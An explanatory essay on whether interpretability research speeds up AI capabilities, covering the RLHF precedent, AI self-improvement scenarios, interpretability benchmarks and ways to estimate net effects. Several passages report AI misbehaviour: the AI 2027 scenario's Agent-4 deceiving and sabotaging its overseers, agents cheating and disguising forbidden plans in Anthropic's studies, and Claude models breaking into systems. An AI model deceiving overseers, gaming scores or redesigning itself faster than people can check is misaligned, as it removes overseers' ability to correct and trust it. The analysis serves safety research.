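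Training on people's approval can make models sycophantic, as the models that Goodfire studied and OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update later confirmed. Christiano can say that researchers are now studying a realistic failure of RLHF, as he had hoped, though his critics can reply that researchers are studying it in products that hundreds of millions of people already use.

In 2023 Nielsen was torn over whether safety researchers should do practical alignment work. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) is more critical. It argues that much of this work speeds up dangerous capabilities without protecting the world from the technologies that powerful AI could help people invent. Developers can reuse alignment methods to build less restricted models, and users can remove the safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open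 model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

Nielsen regards alignment as a form of safety that the market supplies, because customers want AI that does what they ask. His view fits Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF, but leads to the opposite conclusion. If companies will pay for a kind of safety anyway, safety researchers add little by providing it sooner and should work on protections that nobody has a commercial reason to build. Christiano would answer that having the basic methods early let researchers start on harder ones, though his concession about model size weakens that answer.

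### How far the precedent applies to interpretability

RLHF is a poor guide to how often safety research has large commercial effects, because people cite it for its unusual success. It is better evidence of how those effects come about. RLHF improved what customers cared about, at a small fraction of the cost of training a new model, and developers could add it to a model they already had.

Few interpretability methods improve a product as directly as RLHF does. An audit may find that a model is deceptive, but someone still has to fix the model. H3's designers had to turn a finding about induction heads into a new architecture, and most of that architecture's advantages came from other sources. The closest parallel to RLHF is the use of interpretability in training, as in *Features as Rewards*, where probes replace human raters. If such methods become cheap and reliable, they could spread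 for the same reasons RLHF did.

When a safety method sacrifices little performance, it is also hard to get the safety benefit without the commercial one. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a method with a low "alignment tax", meaning a small loss of performance, because developers might not adopt one with a high tax. On their customers' requests, the tax was effectively negative because RLHF improved performance. Developers could therefore have adopted RLHF without caring about safety, so its wide use is weak evidence of how they would treat an audit that cost them money or delayed a release.

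Interpretability probably differs from RLHF most in how soon others would have done the work. Companies had strong reasons to make chatbots follow instructions, and researchers had been training models on human preferences for years. Companies have less reason to find out whether a model is secretly deceptive, so safety researchers may bring auditing tools forward by years, whereas RLHF's developers brought their method forward by months. But this weakens one of Christiano's main defences, that the gain in capabilities would have happened anyway. Interpretability researchers couldn't say that if they made a discovery about networks that nobody else was close to making and it also made training much cheaper.

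RLHF improves safety mainly when people use the trained model instead of a worse-behaved one, so its direct safety benefit grows with deployment. An interpretability audit can help by preventing deployment, and a developer can run one without publishing the method or selling anything. This gives interpretability researchers an option that RLHF's developers mostly lacked. They can reserve a tool for audits and still get much of its safety benefit, if a developer with access to it is willing to hold back a model that fails.

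## Could AI systems use interpretability to improve their own designs?

A developer can reserve an interpretability tool for audits as long as people control who uses it and for what. But AI systems now do some interpretability research themselves, and some critics fear that they will eventually use what they learn to redesign themselves. Their argument has four steps, and each step requires something different:

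1. AI systems learn to do interpretability research with little help. To do this, they must be able to tell a true explanation of a network from one that merely sounds plausible.
2. They find waste in their own networks, or algorithms that they can extract and improve. This works only if trained networks contain such algorithms and the improved versions run efficiently on real chips.
3. They use these findings to build a more capable successor. For interpretability to deserve the blame, the successor must be better than one they could have built by trial and error.
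4. The successor repeats the process, and new versions arrive faster than people can check them. This requires that the gains don't shrink too quickly, and that developers don't wait for the checks.

Suppose the first cycle improves the system by an amount g, and each later cycle brings r times the gain of the one before. If r is less than 1, the total gain approaches

g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

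The total gain from self-improvement depends on r, the size of each gain relative to the one before. If r is 0.5, the total is twice the first gain, and if r is 0.9, it is ten times the first gain. If r is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else limits it, such as a lack of hardware. Self-improvement could therefore be dangerous even if it is limited, but nobody knows the value of r for improvements that come from interpretability.

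### The 2023 warning

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain parts of GPT-2, an earlier, much smaller model. This prompted the forum post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, whose author had taken down an earlier version after a reader worried that it would give someone the idea.

The post describes an AI that understands its own network well enough to write the algorithms it uses as ordinary code. It could then replace parts of the network with that code and improve the code by reasoning about it, using only "pen and paper". It wouldn't need another expensive training run, so shortages of computing power or data would do little to slow it down. An AI that trains a new network also can't be sure that the network will share its goals. According to the post, an AI that edits its own code could avoid this problem, and so would have less reason to hold back from improving itself.

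The author thinks the shakiest assumption behind this scenario may be that the extracted code would run faster, since graphics chips already do a network's matrix multiplications very efficiently. State space models had a similar problem. One commenter expected the conversion to work for some mental functions but not others, and suggested that the author write about added danger instead of suicide.

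The argument also assumes that fully understanding one AI would teach people little about how to align it. If that is wrong, the same breakthrough could help safety as much as capabilities. Another commenter asked whether interpretability would let people detect undesirable goals as they formed. The author doubted that a network's goals are written down anywhere inside it, but agreed that detecting deception would be valuable. The author hoped that people could understand networks well enough to catch deception without AI systems understanding them well enough to rewrite themselves.

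The author wanted to ban AI companies from letting an AI examine its own weights, and to restrict automated interpretability to narrow tools. A reader replied that OpenAI's experiment had probably made a catastrophe slightly less likely, because it helped people check a system. The reader thought the danger would come from taking people out of the process. The author agreed that the work was useful, but thought self-improvement might be too fast for human supervision to be a complete solution.

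How fast AI systems can improve their own designs depends partly on the developer. If a company refuses to run a new version until people have checked the last one, improvement can't go faster than the checks. But the company could lose its lead by waiting, so keeping people in the process may require an agreement between competitors as well as good interpretability tools.

### Interpretability in the AI 2027 scenario

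AI 2027, a fictional scenario based on forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI systems could use interpretability to improve their own designs. Its writers say they aren't particularly attached to this version of events. In the scenario, a company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any person. Agent-4 secretly works against the company, which relies on it to develop a successor.

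Agent-4 first runs huge numbers of small experiments on tiny networks and uses the results to build theories of how networks learn. It turns those theories into more efficient algorithms for tasks such as recognising images, then tests which of its techniques still work on larger networks and applies the ones that do to itself. The resulting system, Agent-5, is partly a neural network and partly readable code, though the code is very long and arcane.

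Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons why using interpretability to redesign AI systems could greatly increase their capabilities. First, training changes a network in small steps that each improve its performance, so the network can get stuck with a design that only a large change would improve. Someone who understood the design could make that change. Second, networks often learn many special-purpose rules where one general algorithm would be better. For example, language models are much worse at arithmetic than calculators, and a designer with very good interpretability tools could build a calculator into the network.

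The second reason is less convincing for arithmetic than it might be for other abilities. Models can already use separate calculators, so building one in mainly saves time. Training also sometimes produces general algorithms, as it did in the small network that learned modular addition.

Interpretability also comes late in the scenario. Before Agent-4 understands its own network, OpenBrain's AI systems are already making about a year of algorithmic progress every week through automated coding, better training methods and a way for models to reason without writing their thoughts as text. Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3, had not been able to understand networks from the bottom up. Interpretability therefore adds a large jump to progress that was already accelerating without it.

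This affects how much blame today's researchers would deserve. If Agent-4 could also do a year of interpretability research in a week, ten years of earlier work by people would save it only about ten weeks. The same ten years might help people much more if they were trying to find out whether Agent-4 was deceiving them. But human research would contribute more to the danger if it gave a weaker system, such as Agent-3, the tools to start redesigning itself earlier.

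### How well AI systems do interpretability research

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on a common interpretability task. Each agent received a concept, such as text written in Portuguese, and a sparse autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It had to find which of the autoencoder's 131,072 features best represented the concept. The agent wrote its own test texts, saw which features they activated, and compared candidates before submitting one. A good set of tests for Portuguese would include English texts about Portuguese, because a feature for text written in Portuguese shouldn't respond to them.

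The researchers compared each agent's choices with reference features that experts had selected. One score measured how strongly the feature responded to the concept compared with the rest of the dictionary, with the expert's feature set at 100. Another measured how well the feature distinguished texts with the concept from similar or unrelated ones. For the third, the researchers steered Gemma with the feature and had an AI judge rate from 0 to 4 how much the concept appeared in its answers. The steering score was

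100 × max(0, [T − max(T₀, Tᵣ)] / 4)

where T is the average rating with steering, T₀ the rating without it, and Tᵣ the rating after steering in a random direction.

| Who chose the feature | Strength of response | Telling texts apart | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
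| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents came close to the experts at finding features that recognise a concept, but their features were only about half as effective at steering what the model wrote. Part of this gap may be because the researchers chose the steering strength differently for the experts' features. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often designed sensible tests but misread the results.

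To redesign a network, an AI has to know which parts cause the network's behaviour, so this weakness matters more for self-improvement than for auditing. For now, the results look a little like the 2023 author's sweet spot. That may change, because agents with higher general capability tended to do better on the benchmark (rank correlation 0.80). The task was also much easier than redesigning a network, since the agents searched an existing catalogue of features in a model far weaker than themselves.

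Other agents do more than search a catalogue. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) explains features and discovers new ones without supervision, and its developers believe it is the first autonomous agent for language models to do both. But Barez and colleagues report in their survey that activation oracles and similar tools haven't given interpretability agents clear gains, and that some agents rely entirely on testing a model's behaviour.

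It is also hard to tell when an agent has explained a network correctly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that designs its own experiments to explain what each component of a circuit does. Its explanations seemed to agree with human-written ones, but closer examination revealed deeper problems with the evaluation. For instance, an agent might repeat a published explanation it had seen in training. A new or more advanced network would have no published explanation for the agent to repeat or for anyone to compare with its answer.

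### AI systems that train other models

AI systems seem to be better at improving models by experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem at once, shared their results and could build on one another's code. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score.

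For all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

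Some of the agents' methods drew on interpretability. To protect models from jailbreaks, they edited the "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that affects whether a model refuses a request. To reduce flattery, they used steering to produce cleaner training examples. This resembles the third step of the self-improvement argument, because AI systems used knowledge of a network's internals to change a network. However, people had discovered these techniques, and the agents used them to make models safer without changing the models' architecture.

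The models didn't become generally more capable either. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, though each drop was within the test's margin of error. The evidence for the self-improvement argument would be much stronger if an AI system found an inefficiency in a network and used that finding to design a more capable one.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65% on a set of alignment tests, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. A weaker AI can therefore already help train a stronger one, and this one did so by trial and error.

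### The companies' own measures

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck. This is an early sign of the problem in step four, although reviewing code is much easier than checking whether a new model is safe. Writing code is also only part of research, and someone still has to choose the problems and judge the results.

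Public tests show rapid progress on some of the other parts. CORE-Bench gives an AI the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But Anthropic adds that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

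Outsiders have little chance to check that evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and concluded that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR reached this conclusion because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and its earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. The self-improvement argument doesn't depend on full automation either, because people could stay involved while understanding less and less of the work.

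Anthropic says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors by themselves. According to The Decoder, the company thinks it is on a path where AI makes research much more efficient while people still decide the direction of that research.

### Would AI systems need interpretability?

One reply to the self-improvement argument is that AI systems will find trial and error cheaper than understanding. This extends Olah's view that automated search is a formidable competitor to deliberate design, and Chen's experiments support it. The agents in those experiments tried 1,601 methods and cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. The agents took most of their methods from the existing literature and improved them by repeated testing. If capabilities research works the same way, withholding interpretability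 findings would do little to slow self-improvement.

Automated trial and error may favour capabilities over safety because it depends on a score, and capabilities are easier to score than rare or hidden misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. Interpretability could help by showing researchers problems that no existing test measures, although using it as a training score might make it less reliable.

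This reply works only while AI systems have enough computing power for their experiments. In AI 2027, Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies that each think about 50 times as fast as a person, equivalent to 15 million people thinking at normal speed. Yet they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because they lack the computing power for all the experiments they want to run. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect abundant AI labour to favour research that takes a lot of thought and little computation, which is how they explain Agent-4's turn to interpretability. Understanding how networks work might then replace some of the experiments that AI systems can't run. But Agent-4 would still need to show that what it learned from tiny networks applied to large ones, and the history of H3 and Hyena suggests that this can be difficult.

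### Checking a successor before trusting it

The other reply is that people will need interpretability most when AI systems design their successors. In the AI 2027 scenario, interpretability provides some of the best evidence against an AI system called Agent-4. Probes repeatedly detect Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work has nothing to do with either. It also performs better on some alignment tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to Agent-4's network, as if it had been putting some of its ability into sabotaging them.

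But the probes also raise false alarms, and a rival company is only two months behind. OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. More reliable tools might have changed one or two votes, enough to prevent a majority. The vote is fictional, but it shows how a modest improvement in interpretability could matter a great deal if it came before the decision.

Real audits have also missed serious problems. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, but says it is still hard to reliably find the most worrying behaviours before release. Anthropic's researchers have found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so checking each agent separately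 might not be enough.

If AI systems do the checking, people also have to trust those systems. In Chen's study, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for cheating by agents based on the same model and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had retrained an existing method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this check caught most of the cheating, because the agents tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

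Writing a successor partly in readable code may not make it easier for people to check than an ordinary network. Agent-5's code is readable mainly to Agent-4, which gives people needlessly confusing explanations of its research, and Pace's doubts about securing a large codebase would apply even if people could read it. Automated interpretability therefore helps people supervise AI only if it gives them explanations they can test. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes systems that let experts in fields such as medicine question a model, receive explanations in their own terms and order specific corrections. This would keep people in the process, though an expert could still accept a convincing explanation that was wrong.

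The ban proposed in 2023 would make this kind of supervision harder. The agents that now do interpretability research are general-purpose models, so allowing only narrow tools would rule out most of them. A less restrictive rule could let an AI inspect its successor but not design one. That would preserve the audits, but an AI that had inspected many networks would also have learned a lot about building them, so the rule would work only if the company could keep it from using that knowledge.

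## Which kinds of interpretability research carry the most capability spillover?

Steering and model editing have the most demonstrated uses for improving models. General theories of how networks work, such as how they store concepts, have fewer, but a breakthrough could apply to every model of the same type. Architectures designed to be interpretable and deception probes (small classifiers trained to spot lies) probably carry the least spillover.

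### Four ways to sort the research

People in the debate judge a project's capability spillover by what it studies, how far its findings transfer, whether it produces a diagnosis or an intervention, and whether it reduces model performance.

Research on deception or on a model's values seems less useful for building a more capable model than research on how transformers work in general. But safety research can still have other uses. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, one commenter worried that research on when language models show awareness of their own situation could help somebody make that awareness much stronger.

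Findings that apply to only one model have less capability spillover. A researcher defending an interpretability tool against the concern that it would advance capabilities argued that any gains would mostly be limited to the model being studied. For example, the tool might show that a model was biased in some domain and needed more varied data there, which wouldn't improve other models. Findings about induction heads had a much wider effect, influencing the H3 and Hyena architectures.

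In a 2023 essay on when interpretability does more harm than good, Nicholas Kross proposed several rules of thumb based on human control. Kross considers a project dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of a model's thinking without a reliable way to change it, or if it makes powerful models easier to train. Kross considers a project less dangerous if it helps people steer a model, or makes a model safer by making it less powerful or less general.

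The rule about sharper pictures seems too strict, because a developer can refuse to release a model if an audit detects deception, even if the audit offers no way to change the model. Kross, however, expects developers to use such knowledge to make their models more capable, or to fix shallow faults and then trust the models too much.

The rules can also contradict each other. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes an experiment in which training only the list of numbers used for steering matched the reasoning performance of models fully tuned by reinforcement learning. This method is less dangerous under Kross's rules because it steers models, but more dangerous because it makes capable models cheaper to train.

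Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, thought it might be especially important to publish methods that make models easier to understand but worse at their tasks, since developers gain little from copying these methods.

### The main kinds of research

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* covers over 200 papers, and most of the capability examples in this table come from it.

| Kind of research | How it could help safety | How it could help capabilities | Evidence so far |
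|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for deception | Warn that a model may be lying | Similar probes can flag mistakes in reasoning | Probes detect harmful requests cheaply, and others detect faulty reasoning steps |
| Sparse autoencoder dictionaries | Reveal concepts nobody thought to look for | Find features to amplify for better reasoning | Little advantage in controlled audits, some reported gains in reasoning |
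| Circuit analysis | Show whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones | Show which components a model can do without | No reliable benefit in a controlled audit, but savings in memory on long texts |
| Theory of superposition and training dynamics | Make audits more complete and predict new abilities | Suggest better architectures and training schedules | Partly inspired H3, and can track learning in small networks |
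| Steering and model editing | Suppress harmful behaviour or remove dangerous knowledge | Improve reasoning and update facts | Successes for both, often with side effects |
| Training-data attribution | Find examples that teach harmful behaviour | Find examples that teach useful skills | Large reductions in toxicity in small models |
| Inherently interpretable architectures | Make models easier to audit | Suggest designs that also perform better | Usually perform worse on large, complex tasks |

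Steering methods can serve both safety and capabilities. Researchers have used sparse autoencoder features to reduce toxic output, and have also amplified features linked to uncertainty and exploratory thinking to make reasoning more robust. Others found a direction in a model's activations that makes the model more likely to go back and correct itself. Many papers report success, but that doesn't show that leading developers use these methods or that the methods work better than ordinary training. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* warns that changing a very small number of neurons can substantially damage a model's general language ability.

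Circuit analysis has contributed to capabilities mostly by helping make models more efficient to run. On long texts, only some attention heads need to retrieve information from far back. Once researchers know which ones do, they can give the others a fixed-length memory.

Research on training dynamics can affect decisions about training. Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later learn a rule that works on new ones, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that in networks learning modular addition, the mechanism for the general rule forms gradually, even while the usual test score shows no progress. Someone who could see this happening would know to continue training. Nanda wrote in 2023 that he would be surprised if his work on grokking were directly useful for capabilities. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* now lists it among the ways to make training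 more efficient. He may still be right about large models, because modular addition is a much simpler task than predicting language.

### Tracing abilities to training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. It takes a lot of computation, which limits its use on larger models, as *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) points out.

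*Concept Influence* (2026) ranked a public collection of conversations by how much each would contribute to an "evil" trait, then trained a model on only the safest ones. Before this training, the model scored about 0.5 for evil and 38 on a test of following instructions. Training on all the conversations raised these scores to about 2.3 and 67. Using only the safest conversations improved the trade-off between safety and following instructions but didn't eliminate it. A developer could use that improvement to get a safer model that follows instructions equally well, or one that follows instructions better and is no more dangerous.

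In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose finding out what makes the most useful documents useful, then turning the answer into a rule for selecting new data. This would make attribution useful beyond a single model, whereas a ranking of documents applies only to the training run it was made for. If this works, it will also increase the spillover, because any developer could use the rule. They acknowledge that this research is dual-use, since knowing which data produces which abilities could help someone poison a model or concentrate harmful skills in it.

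Their main example is an earlier project that traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model to its training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest attribution scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but worsened the model's perplexity by 21%. The document scores did not distinguish toxic passages from common function words and odd words in harmless text. After separating these, the team penalised small clusters of toxic words during training, which made up about 2% of all tokens. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters, while fluency stayed within its normal range.

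A developer could trace mathematical ability the same way and give its sources more weight. Matlin and colleagues note that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has learned it, so this may be harder than removing toxicity. Attribution could therefore be better at showing developers what to leave out than what to add. It is also unclear whether developers need attribution. Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, and say their position fails if attribution can't outperform less demanding ways of selecting data given the same total resources. But Patel and Han found that better data produced most of the recent gains in their experiment, which suggests that an attribution method that did outperform the alternatives could matter a lot.

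### Why interpretable models tend to perform worse

Casper told Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI safety research, that building interpretability into a network usually lowers its performance. One reason may be that networks rely on patterns people can't see. Casper described an experiment in which researchers altered images very slightly so that a classifier mistook them for something else, such as a cat, then labelled each image with the classifier's wrong answer. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images could still classify unaltered ones. The invisible patterns carried real information, which a model limited to human concepts couldn't use.

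Casper hopes for a compromise between networks that perform as well as possible and networks too constrained to be useful. He thinks researchers should try combining methods, because some may make a model much easier to understand with only a small loss of performance. He mentions pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, leaving less to inspect. But pruning can also make a model cheaper to run, so even a method that lowers performance may attract developers.

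If making a model interpretable greatly reduces its performance, that limits the safety benefit as well as the spillover. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one participant compared building slower but safer AI to making a very safe campfire next to someone else's huge bonfire. If other developers keep building opaque models, an interpretable model that few people want to use doesn't protect anyone from the opaque ones.

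### Should researchers concentrate on models' values?

One critic in the same discussion argued that exploratory research mostly advances capabilities, because improving capabilities is easier than aligning a model and more people work on it, so general findings will be used more for capabilities. The critic compared Anthropic's attempt to understand transformers in general, which helped inspire new architectures, with research on how models represent values, which had produced an early form of steering. The critic recommended focusing on values or other subjects directly relevant to alignment, and said researchers could still explore ambitiously as long as they published only results relevant to their target.

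Steering came out of research on values, but it now has a capabilities use, since developers can use it to improve reasoning. Exploratory research has also produced alignment methods. One participant recalled that a similar steering technique grew out of research on a network that plays the board game Othello.

Someone else questioned the claim that general findings favour whichever field is easier. A field may be easier because it already has many workable methods, in which case one more adds little. Suppose a field needs one method that works and has n candidates, each with an independent probability p of working. Another candidate with the same chance makes the difference with probability

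p(1 − p)ⁿ

If capabilities researchers have 20 candidates that each have a 20% chance of success, another like them would be the only one to succeed about 0.2% of the time. If alignment researchers have two candidates that each have a 5% chance, a third would be the only one to succeed about 4.5% of the time. This calculation understates what capabilities researchers would gain, because they don't stop after one success and several improvements can add up.

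The main argument for broad research is that nobody knows which problems will matter. A participant in the discussion accepted that targeted research may be faster and cheaper for the problems it targets, but thought ambitious research was more likely to help with problems "that you didn't know existed". In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob similarly says that people can't yet tell which worrying behaviours will prove important and which will look silly in retrospect, so the field should try to understand more things.

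Detecting even a known problem may require a broad understanding of the model. Casper described a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of a particular enormous number, then turns against people. Ordinary tests would almost certainly never include those factors. An auditor who could read the network might find the part that checks for them, but it would look like arithmetic, not deception. Filan similarly argued that nearly every output is appropriate in some situation, so detecting a bad trigger requires telling it from a good one.

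In 2023, Nanda supported broad interpretability research and wanted a large field that valued scientific understanding, not one whose goal was to "make a number go up". He expected a real understanding of models to help both alignment and capabilities, but considered this research far better overall than most capabilities work. By late 2025, his team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on test tasks, such as identifying a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Nanda told Robert Wiblin on a podcast that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

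He gave up that vision because he no longer saw a way to understand reliably what models are thinking, not because of the critic's worry about spillover. His new approach targets safety problems, as the critic wanted. But *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) reports that it relies on lightweight tools such as probes and steering, and developers can easily turn these to other uses. His team also still allows exploratory projects if researchers check the results on a test task.

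Others think a pragmatic approach loses something. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers have to commit either to understanding a model or to improving a measurement. Ngo's argument about electricity also appears in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, with Newton and Darwin as the examples. But if researchers can't predict how a major breakthrough will be useful, they can't predict how it would affect capabilities either. The argument is therefore a reason to expect broad research to have large effects, but not necessarily good ones.

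### One project judged four ways

If research is judged by its subject, a method for decoding the superposed concepts in any transformer is risky because it reveals a general mechanism. The critic in the H3 discussion expected a solution to superposition to do more harm than good, while Nanda thought in 2023 that a solution was well worth the effect on capabilities.

The method also works on every transformer, which increases the spillover, but auditors would want a tool that works on every model too. Hobbhahn and Chan's safer option, a sparse coding scheme, may be less useful to capabilities researchers partly because it reveals less about how networks in general store concepts.

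The method decodes concepts without changing them, so its output is a diagnosis. That makes the project dangerous by Kross's rule, but reassuring to someone who worries about companies using interpretability in training. If researchers learned to edit the decoded concepts, Kross would worry less and the other person would worry more.

The effect on performance depends on the kind of solution. Decoding an existing model leaves its performance unchanged. Researchers could instead build networks that store each concept in its own unit, but a layer with 10,000 units could then hold only 10,000 concepts, far fewer than the millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. This design would probably perform much worse, and few developers would copy it. A theory that showed how to pack concepts together more efficiently would improve performance, and could produce the tenfold saving in computation that Hobbhahn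 and Chan imagined.

The verdict also depends on when powerful AI arrives. The critic thought a solution would help alignment in many ways in the short term, so it would look better the sooner powerful AI was due. With more time, developers could use the same insight to design better architectures.

Of the four properties, performance is the easiest for researchers to check before they publish. They can train small networks with and without the new design and compare how much computation each needs. If the design greatly reduces computation, they have a good reason to hold it back. Finding no reduction is less conclusive, because small tests can miss gains that grow with scale.

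## Can interpretability's net effect be estimated?

Researchers can learn something about the risk of one project by testing a design on small networks. Funders and critics want to know about the whole field, so they need a way to add up many projects of very different sizes. They can start from the relative test, now letting s be the number of days by which a piece of research brings adequate safety forward and c the number of days by which it brings dangerous capability forward.

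### From a finding to days gained and lost

A finding has no effect until somebody uses it. Suppose it would bring adequate safety forward by S days if safety researchers used it, and that they have a probability a of doing so. It would bring dangerous capability forward by C days if developers used it, with probability b. Someone else might also have made the discovery a little later. If safety researchers would otherwise have had it, or something as good, after D days, it can't save them more than D days. Developers face the same limit, E. The expected effects are then roughly

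s = a × min(S, D)

c = b × min(C, E)

where min means the smaller of the two numbers.

Suppose two imaginary findings are each worth 100 days to either side if it uses them. The first is a tool that traces faults to training examples. Each side has a 50% chance of using it, but without it developers would have found a substitute by trial and error within 20 days, while safety researchers would have waited two years. The expected gain is therefore 50 days for safety (s) and 10 for capabilities (c). The second is a theory of how networks store concepts, which nobody else was close to finding. Developers have a 90% chance of using it because it makes training cheaper, but safety researchers have only a 30% chance because turning it into an audit takes much more work. This makes s 30 and c 90. On balance, the tool is beneficial and the theory is harmful, even though both are worth the same to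 anyone who uses them.

The formula also treats every day as equally valuable, which some people dispute. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Bushnaq urges researchers to agree early on how to share sensitive findings, because working this out later would use up time "near the end, when time is even more precious". Christiano likewise expected most useful safety work to happen once systems were nearly dangerous. If v is the value of each day that safety gains and w the value of each day lost to faster capabilities, the research helps when

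v × s > w × c

Suppose a day now, while models are still weak, is worth a third of a day in the final year before powerful AI. If a finding saves safety researchers 20 days in the final year but speeds up capabilities enough to lose 30 days now, it helps even though c (30) is larger than s (20), because the 30 early days are worth only 10 late ones. Conversely, a finding that saves 30 days of safety work now does harm if developers use it to cut 20 days from the final year. People who rely on legislation, which takes years to pass, may value early days as highly as late ones, and for them simply comparing s with c is about right.

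### One costly paper in a hundred

A hypothetical field publishes 100 papers. One brings dangerous AI forward by 60 days and the other 99 have no capability spillover, an average of 0.6 days per paper. If each paper also brings safety forward by half a day, the field advances safety by 50 days and dangerous AI by 60, so it does net harm even though 99 of its papers did only good. The table shows the result for different values of these invented numbers, assuming that the effects add up.

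| Safety gain from each ordinary paper | Safety gain from the rare paper | Capability cost of the rare paper | Balance for all 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | 0.5 days | 60 days | −10 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 60 days | +40 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 180 days | −80 days |
| 0.5 days | 90 days | 60 days | +79.5 days |

Hobbhahn and Chan think most findings lead to no major advance, while a few, such as the original transformer paper, have enormous effects. They warn that someone who has published five minor findings without causing harm shouldn't conclude that a major publication will go well too.

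In the example, even if the danger were real, five harmless papers in a row would happen about 95% of the time (0.99⁵), and 100 in a row would happen 37% of the time. The probability would drop below 5%, the usual threshold for ruling something out, after about 300 harmless papers.

Even that overstates what a clean record shows, because it assumes that every paper is equally likely to be harmful. Hobbhahn and Chan think that publishing further evidence for an earlier finding, such as another circuit, carries very low risk, and that publishing foundational insights is much riskier. Three hundred papers that each describe another circuit are therefore poor evidence about the effects of a general theory of superposition.

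Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that a poor safety record is just as weak a guide to future benefits. They say the possibility of rare, very large benefits makes their own argument hard to evaluate. The last row of the table shows why. If the same paper brings capabilities forward by 60 days and safety forward by 90, the field may look both harmless and fairly useless for years before a single finding determines whether it was worthwhile. An estimate of interpretability's net effect should therefore focus mostly on how likely such a finding is and how much it would advance safety and capabilities, although these are the questions with the least evidence.

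### Measuring instead of guessing

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend first measuring how much a method improves a safety score, then how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on standard tasks. If the safety score rises and capabilities stay the same, the method has improved the balance between safety and capabilities. If both rise, the effect on total risk is unclear, because a more capable model can avoid accidents but can also do more damage.

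Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, in which a model has to recognize inputs unlike anything it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at this. But some methods improve anomaly detection without making the classifier much more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to pursue those methods. The same approach was proposed by the defender of interpretability who challenged critics in 2023 to name an advance it had decisively influenced. He suggested measuring how well a method detects trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, and whether it also makes the model more accurate.

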